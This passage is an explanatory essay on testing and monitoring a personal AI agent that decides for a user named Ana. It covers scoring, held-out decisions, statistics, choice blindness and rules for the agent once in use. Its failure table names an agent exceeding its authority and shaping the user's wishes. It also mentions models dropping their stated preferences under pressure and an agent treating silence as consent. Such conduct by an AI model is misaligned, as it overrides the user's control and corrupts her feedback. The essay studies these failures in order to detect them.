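Suppose s is 100 euros. A cautious agent produces 100 euros of net value a month for Ana but takes 60% of the effort of doing the work herself. A bolder one makes more mistakes and produces 60 euros, but takes only 10% of the effort:

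| Agent | U | P | Score if λ = 0.4 | Score if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.76 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Bold | 0.54 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The cautious agent scores better if λ is 0.4, and the bold one scores better if it is 0.5. A company that sets λ for all its customers is therefore deciding for them how much an interruption matters. Ana may also mind questions about parking much more than questions about Marko.

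Wu and colleagues subtract the burden instead of dividing by it, so that an agent that needs no supervision doesn't get an infinite score. They also set no upper limit on P, because an agent that creates endless work should keep scoring worse. But U can't fall below −1, so the score barely falls as a large loss grows. With s at 100 euros, a net loss of 300 euros gives a U of −0.995, and losing Ana's entire 70,000-euro fund gives −1.000. If λ is 0.5, an agent could make up that difference by reducing the supervision Ana has to do by one percentage point.

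A larger s would separate the two losses, but it would also reduce the value of answering Ana's mail to almost nothing. Scoring her mail and her savings separately would help, since Wu and colleagues allow a different scale for each type of task. Even then, a builder should set firm limits outside the index on the largest losses, so that an agent can't offset the risk of emptying her fund by asking her fewer questions.

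## A test plan for finding the failures

Somebody should test the agent before Ana lets it handle anything more important than parking permits. The plan below needs about 200 of her decisions and several hours of her time. It works only while she is well, because most steps depend on her answers.

### Write down what counts as a right answer

The builder first writes down, for each kind of decision, which standard the agent follows and which of Ana's preferences it should match. Ana then approves the list. For invitations, the agent might have to match what she would choose if she knew whether Marko was away. For the share fund, it might have to match the priorities she states on a calm day.

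The tester can't mark anything without this list. Ana's two panic sales are right answers if the agent should copy her choices but wrong if it should follow her priorities. A builder who chooses between these targets after seeing the results can pick whichever makes the agent look better.

Each decision also needs a separate mark for the quality of the work. Xu and colleagues recommend this because an agent that predicts a person faithfully can reproduce her mistakes. In a letter to the bank, the agent might make the choice Ana would have made and still get the account number wrong.

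### Collect decisions and hide them from the agent

The tester then collects about 200 of Ana's real decisions, along with the options she turned down and what she knew at the time. The agent must not see any of them. *Beyond Recall* (2026), a test on 14 historical figures, split each person's autobiography in half. It used one half to build a description of the person and the other only to write questions about how that person would respond.

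When hiding a decision, the tester should remove everything about it, including later remarks. Splitting Ana's mail message by message would not do this, because she may have written to her sister the next day that she was glad she had said no. This is easy to get wrong. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, first divided a set of math problems by difficulty level, then found that most of the original questions in one part also appeared in the other as easier or harder versions. Hiding Ana's most recent decisions is also better than hiding a random selection, since a working agent always has to predict later decisions from earlier ones.

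Sometimes the agent will choose differently from Ana because she knew a fact the agent didn't have, such as Marko being away that weekend. The tester should add the fact and run the case again. If the agent now makes the same choice as Ana, the missing fact caused the failure. If it still declines the invitation, its model of her is probably wrong.

Real decisions won't cover everything, so the tester also needs 20 or 30 invented ones. In one, share prices fall when Marko's reserve is already full, which distinguishes fear for his rent from fear of seeing prices fall. In another, two carers have identical references but different surnames. Ana's answers to invented cases need a separate score, because she may say she would hold her shares but sell them when prices actually fall.

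### Ask Ana twice

Ana decides 100 of the cases again, and once more about four weeks later. The tester should choose minor cases and change the names, so that Ana is less likely to remember what she did. She also says how sure she is. She must answer before she sees the agent's prediction, as the 88 participants did in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (Chan, Di and colleagues, 2025), which tested digital twins that fill in surveys.

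Brunet argues that a tester should compare a copy with the person's own variation over time, never with a single reference answer. A simple way to do this is to score the agent against both of Ana's new answers and average the scores. If she says yes in March and no in April, the agent gets half a mark for either answer, so questions she is torn on can't make it look much better or worse than other agents.

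### Run the agent beside simpler predictors

The same cases go to three other predictors:

- The commonest-answer predictor always gives Ana's usual answer to that kind of request. Where other people have answered the same question, a second version gives theirs.
- The demographics-only version uses the same model and instructions as the agent, but its profile of Ana contains only facts such as her age, sex and job. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* built one this way by leaving the other sections out of each person's profile.
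- Ana's sister reads the same descriptions, without talking to Ana, and may answer "I don't know".

The tester should also run the agent with another person's records and with none at all. Both checks are necessary because the personal adjustments that Ye and colleagues tried predicted a person's speech better than somebody else's adjustments did, but no better than using no adjustment. The first check alone would have made them look useful.

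Xu and colleagues suggest also comparing the agent with an assistant that simply knows the person's preferences. Ana could write hers on one page. If an assistant with that page does as well as the agent, she has no reason to hand over ten years of mail.

### How many decisions are enough

A score from a sample of decisions depends partly on which decisions happened to be in it. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary from sample to sample. If the agent matches Ana on a share p of n unrelated decisions, the standard error is

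√[p(1 − p) / n].

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting it beside every score. About 95% of the time, the true rate lies within roughly two standard errors of the measured one. For an agent that matches Ana 73% of the time:

| Decisions | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.3 points | 61% to 85% |
| 200 | 3.1 points | 67% to 79% |

Suppose the agent has to beat a fixed baseline of 65%, known before the test. With 50 decisions, its 8-point lead could easily be luck. With 200, the lead is about two and a half standard errors, which is fairly clear. But even with 200 decisions, an agent whose true rate was 73% would still fail to show a clear lead in about one test in three. Reducing that to one in five would take about 270 decisions.

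This formula is unreliable for small samples. In simulations from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), ranges meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. If the agent gets ten out of ten, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if its accuracy were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which gives a range of 72% to 100% for ten out of ten.

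Related decisions also tell the tester less than unrelated ones. If Ana made five decisions about one family visit, an agent that misunderstood the visit may get all five wrong. The usual correction divides the number of decisions by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of decisions in each group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 200 decisions in groups of five and a ρ of 0.3, the divisor is 2.2. The 200 decisions are then worth only about 91, the standard error rises to 4.7 points, and the 8-point lead is no longer clear. Qiu found a much larger effect in math problems. Scores on 100 problems typically varied by 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. It is therefore better to take one decision from each of 100 episodes in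 Ana's life than ten from each of ten.

### Comparing two predictors on the same decisions

Ana's sister answers the same 200 cases as the agent. Her score isn't fixed, and the tester needs to know whether the agent really did better. Suppose the agent gets 146 right (73%) and she gets 130 (65%). If the tester treated the scores as coming from two unrelated sets of cases, the standard error of the difference would be 4.6 points, and an 8-point lead would not be clear evidence that the agent did better.

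But some cases are easy for both of them and others are hard for both. Those cases can't show who is better, so a paired test uses only the cases where one was right and the other wrong. Let b be the number that only the agent got right, and c the number that only the sister got right. McNemar's test, in the form given by *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), calculates

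χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

A result above 3.84 would arise by chance less than about 5% of the time if the two were equally good. The same totals can lead to different conclusions:

| Only the agent right | Only the sister right | χ² | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 8 | 7.0 | the agent is probably better |
| 50 | 34 | 2.7 | could be luck |

The two percentages alone would not distinguish these, so the results should list whether each predictor was right on each case. When there are few cases that only one predictor got right, an exact version of the test is safer. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) describes it as calculating how likely such a split would be if each of those cases were a coin toss.

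### Score by type of decision and by stakes

An agent that matches Ana on 73% of 200 decisions may have matched her on 128 of 160 small ones (80%) and 18 of 40 large ones (45%). She would want to know that before giving it access to her savings. The tester should therefore report the match rate for each type of decision, with its range, and list every expensive mistake.

The test should also score the agent's confident answers separately. In Chan and colleagues' experiment, a twin answered alone only when its estimated confidence was above 75%, which happened on about half of the questions. On a seven-point scale, its average error was 0.97 points on those questions and 1.22 on the full set. The filter reduced the error, but not enough to justify assuming that a confident answer was right.

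Testing soon becomes impossible as decisions get larger. If a question costs Ana 2 euros, the agent has to be right 99% of the time before it may risk 200 euros without asking. To be reasonably sure of that, the tester would need to see it get about 300 such decisions right in a row, because an agent that was right exactly 99% of the time would manage this only once in 20 attempts. For a 3,000-euro mistake with the share fund, the tester would need about 4,500 decisions without an error. Ana has made only two, so no realistic test could show that the agent should sell her shares without asking.

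### Ten failures and how to expose them

An overall score can hide all of the following failures:

| Failure | Symptom | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Answering as the average person | It does well only where Ana agrees with most people | Score the cases where her answer is unusual |
| Stereotyping | It makes the same errors as the demographics-only version | Change only her age or job in the profile and see whether its answers change |
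| Exaggeration | Ana declines most Saturday invitations, and it declines all of them | Compare how often, and how strongly, each gives the answer she is known for |
| Excess rationality | It picks the most profitable option more often than she does | Include choices where she knowingly gave up money or decided in a hurry |
| Importing the model's own values | It leans the same way whoever the principal is | Run it with an empty profile, then run Ana's records on another company's model |
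| Copying mistakes | It repeats choices she regrets | Have her mark her regrets on a calm day, and score those cases separately |
| Preserving an outdated self | It matches her answers from five years ago better than her present ones | Score it against dated answers to the same questions |
| Sounding right while choosing wrongly | Her sister takes its messages for Ana's, but the decisions differ | Remove the wording and score only the decision |
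| Exceeding authority | It does what she would have wanted without permission | Plant tasks that she would approve but has not authorized, then check the log |
| Shaping the principal's wishes | Her answers move toward its predictions | Hide its suggestions for some decisions and compare how her answers change |

Whether excess rationality and copied mistakes are failures depends on the list of right answers that Ana approved.

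Some failures are hard to see in ordinary test cases. In one study in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, imagining time pressure changed people's answers more than it changed their twins'. If Ana is calm and unhurried for every test decision, the agent's excess rationality may not show up.

An agent can also make Ana's life more ordinary without choosing anything she dislikes. *The Basic B\*\*\* Effect* (2025) had GPT-4o recommend one of two Facebook pages that a user already followed, using choices from 1,000 people. Neither answer could be clearly wrong, but the agents' selections were less distinctive than the users' own. To catch this, a tester would compare the popularity of the restaurants and holidays the agent picks with the popularity of those Ana picks herself.

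Asking Ana whether she is happy with the agent is a poor test of whether it has influenced her. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that advice drawing on a person's own circumstances changed people's decisions. They noticed being influenced more, but their ratings of the AI's quality, likeability and trustworthiness did not clearly change.

### What blind review can settle

The agent disagreed with Ana in 54 of the 200 cases. To find out how much these disagreements matter, the tester shows her both answers to each case without saying which is hers. Somebody should first rewrite the two answers in the same plain style and at the same length, or she may recognize her own. She can choose either answer, both or neither.

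This review can separate serious mistakes from trivial ones. A disagreement over how to reply to a walking club hardly matters if Ana finds both replies acceptable. But if a choice that takes money from Marko's reserve horrifies her, it matters a great deal, even if it happens only once. Review can also uncover Ana's own mistakes, such as declining an invitation because she misread the date.

Suppose she prefers the agent's answer in 22 of the 54 cases. Adding these to the 146 matches and reporting 84% agreement would be misleading, because she may endorse a plausible answer that she would never have given herself. Reviewing only the disagreements can also raise the agent's score but never lower it, because she has no chance to reject answers on which she and the agent agreed.

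People are generally too willing to accept descriptions of themselves. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes the Barnum effect, in which people take vague statements that would fit almost anyone as uniquely true of them. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), participants generally found made-up predictions about their behavior convincing, whether the supposed source was an AI, astrology or a personality test.

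The tester can measure this by including some pairs where the rival answer came from a stranger. If Ana prefers the agent's answers 41% of the time and the stranger's 38% of the time, the agent's answers are plausible, but there is little sign that they suit her in particular. Some pairs should also compare an answer that she and the agent both gave with a different one.

### Choice blindness

People sometimes defend the opposite of the answer they gave. In choice blindness, people apparently don't notice that someone has swapped their choice for another. In the first experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, then had to explain their choice while looking at a photo of the other face. They pointed out the swap at the time in only 13% of cases.

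People can also miss reversals of their own moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, had 160 people rate their agreement with 12 statements, then used a hidden paper slip to reverse the meaning of two. Participants failed to correct a little over half of the reversals, and 69% accepted at least one. Even when they had chosen an extreme end of the scale, they missed 31% of the reversals. Many argued coherently for the opposite of their original view.

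*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) used a task closer to Ana's review. Fifty people chose the better of two AI-written replies and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had selected. They failed to report the swap in 91% of these cases. A language model would not be a safe replacement for Ana as reviewer, because most of the models Wu tested gave up their preferences when the experimenter merely said he disagreed.

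It is less clear how many of these people were really fooled. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments with 64 people, who were afterwards asked to pick out the swapped choices. It estimates that participants had noticed 65.5% of the swaps they did not report, with 83% for color photographs but only 29% for faces. Some people may have worked out the answer only when asked. Of those who had noticed a swap but not reported it, some thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others took it for part of the experiment. Participants were also less likely to report a swap when they had been unsure of their choice.

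Accepting a swapped answer doesn't necessarily change what someone wants, either. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, altered some of the ratings that 88 people had given to faces. The participants missed nearly 41% of the changes. But when they later tried to recall their original ratings, they gave the altered one in only 3% of cases.

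Blind review differs from these experiments because nobody tells Ana anything false about her choice. The experiments are still a good reason to save her original answers before the review begins and never to show her the agent's answer as her own. They also weaken the evidence from approval screens. If the agent reports "I declined the dinner, as you wanted" and Ana says nothing, she may agree, she may have missed the mistake, or she may have noticed it and assumed it was hers. In the last two cases, the agent would be wrong to record her silence as a preference.

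### Rules for an agent in use

The test describes the agent and Ana as they were that month. Once the agent is working, these rules would help to catch later failures:

- **Keep checking.** Each week, Ana answers two randomly chosen messages before seeing the agent's replies, including some where it is confident. If it disagrees with her on six or more of the 26 in a quarter, she takes that kind of decision back. An agent that was still right 90% of the time would trigger this rule in about 4% of quarters, and one that had fallen to 70% would trigger it in about 84%.
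- **Test again after any change to the model.** The old score applies only to the old model.
- **Ask again when her life changes.** If Marko finds work, or Ana becomes ill or loses somebody close to her, the agent asks about the instructions this affects. It asks about all standing instructions once a year. It records her reasons, and shows her the old answer only after she has given a new one.
- **Treat unauthorized acts separately from errors.** After a single one, Ana or the builder suspends the agent's power to do that kind of thing, even if she is pleased with the result.
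- **Stop relying on the score if she loses capacity.** The agent stops acting on its predictions and shows her attorney the dated evidence.
- **Let her leave easily.** Brunet wants people who are copied to consent to how their data will be used and for how long, with a right to withdraw. If Ana withdraws, the builder cancels the agent's access to her accounts, tells the bank, and deletes her records. The builder must also delete any model trained on them, because erasing her mail does not remove what a model has already learned from it.
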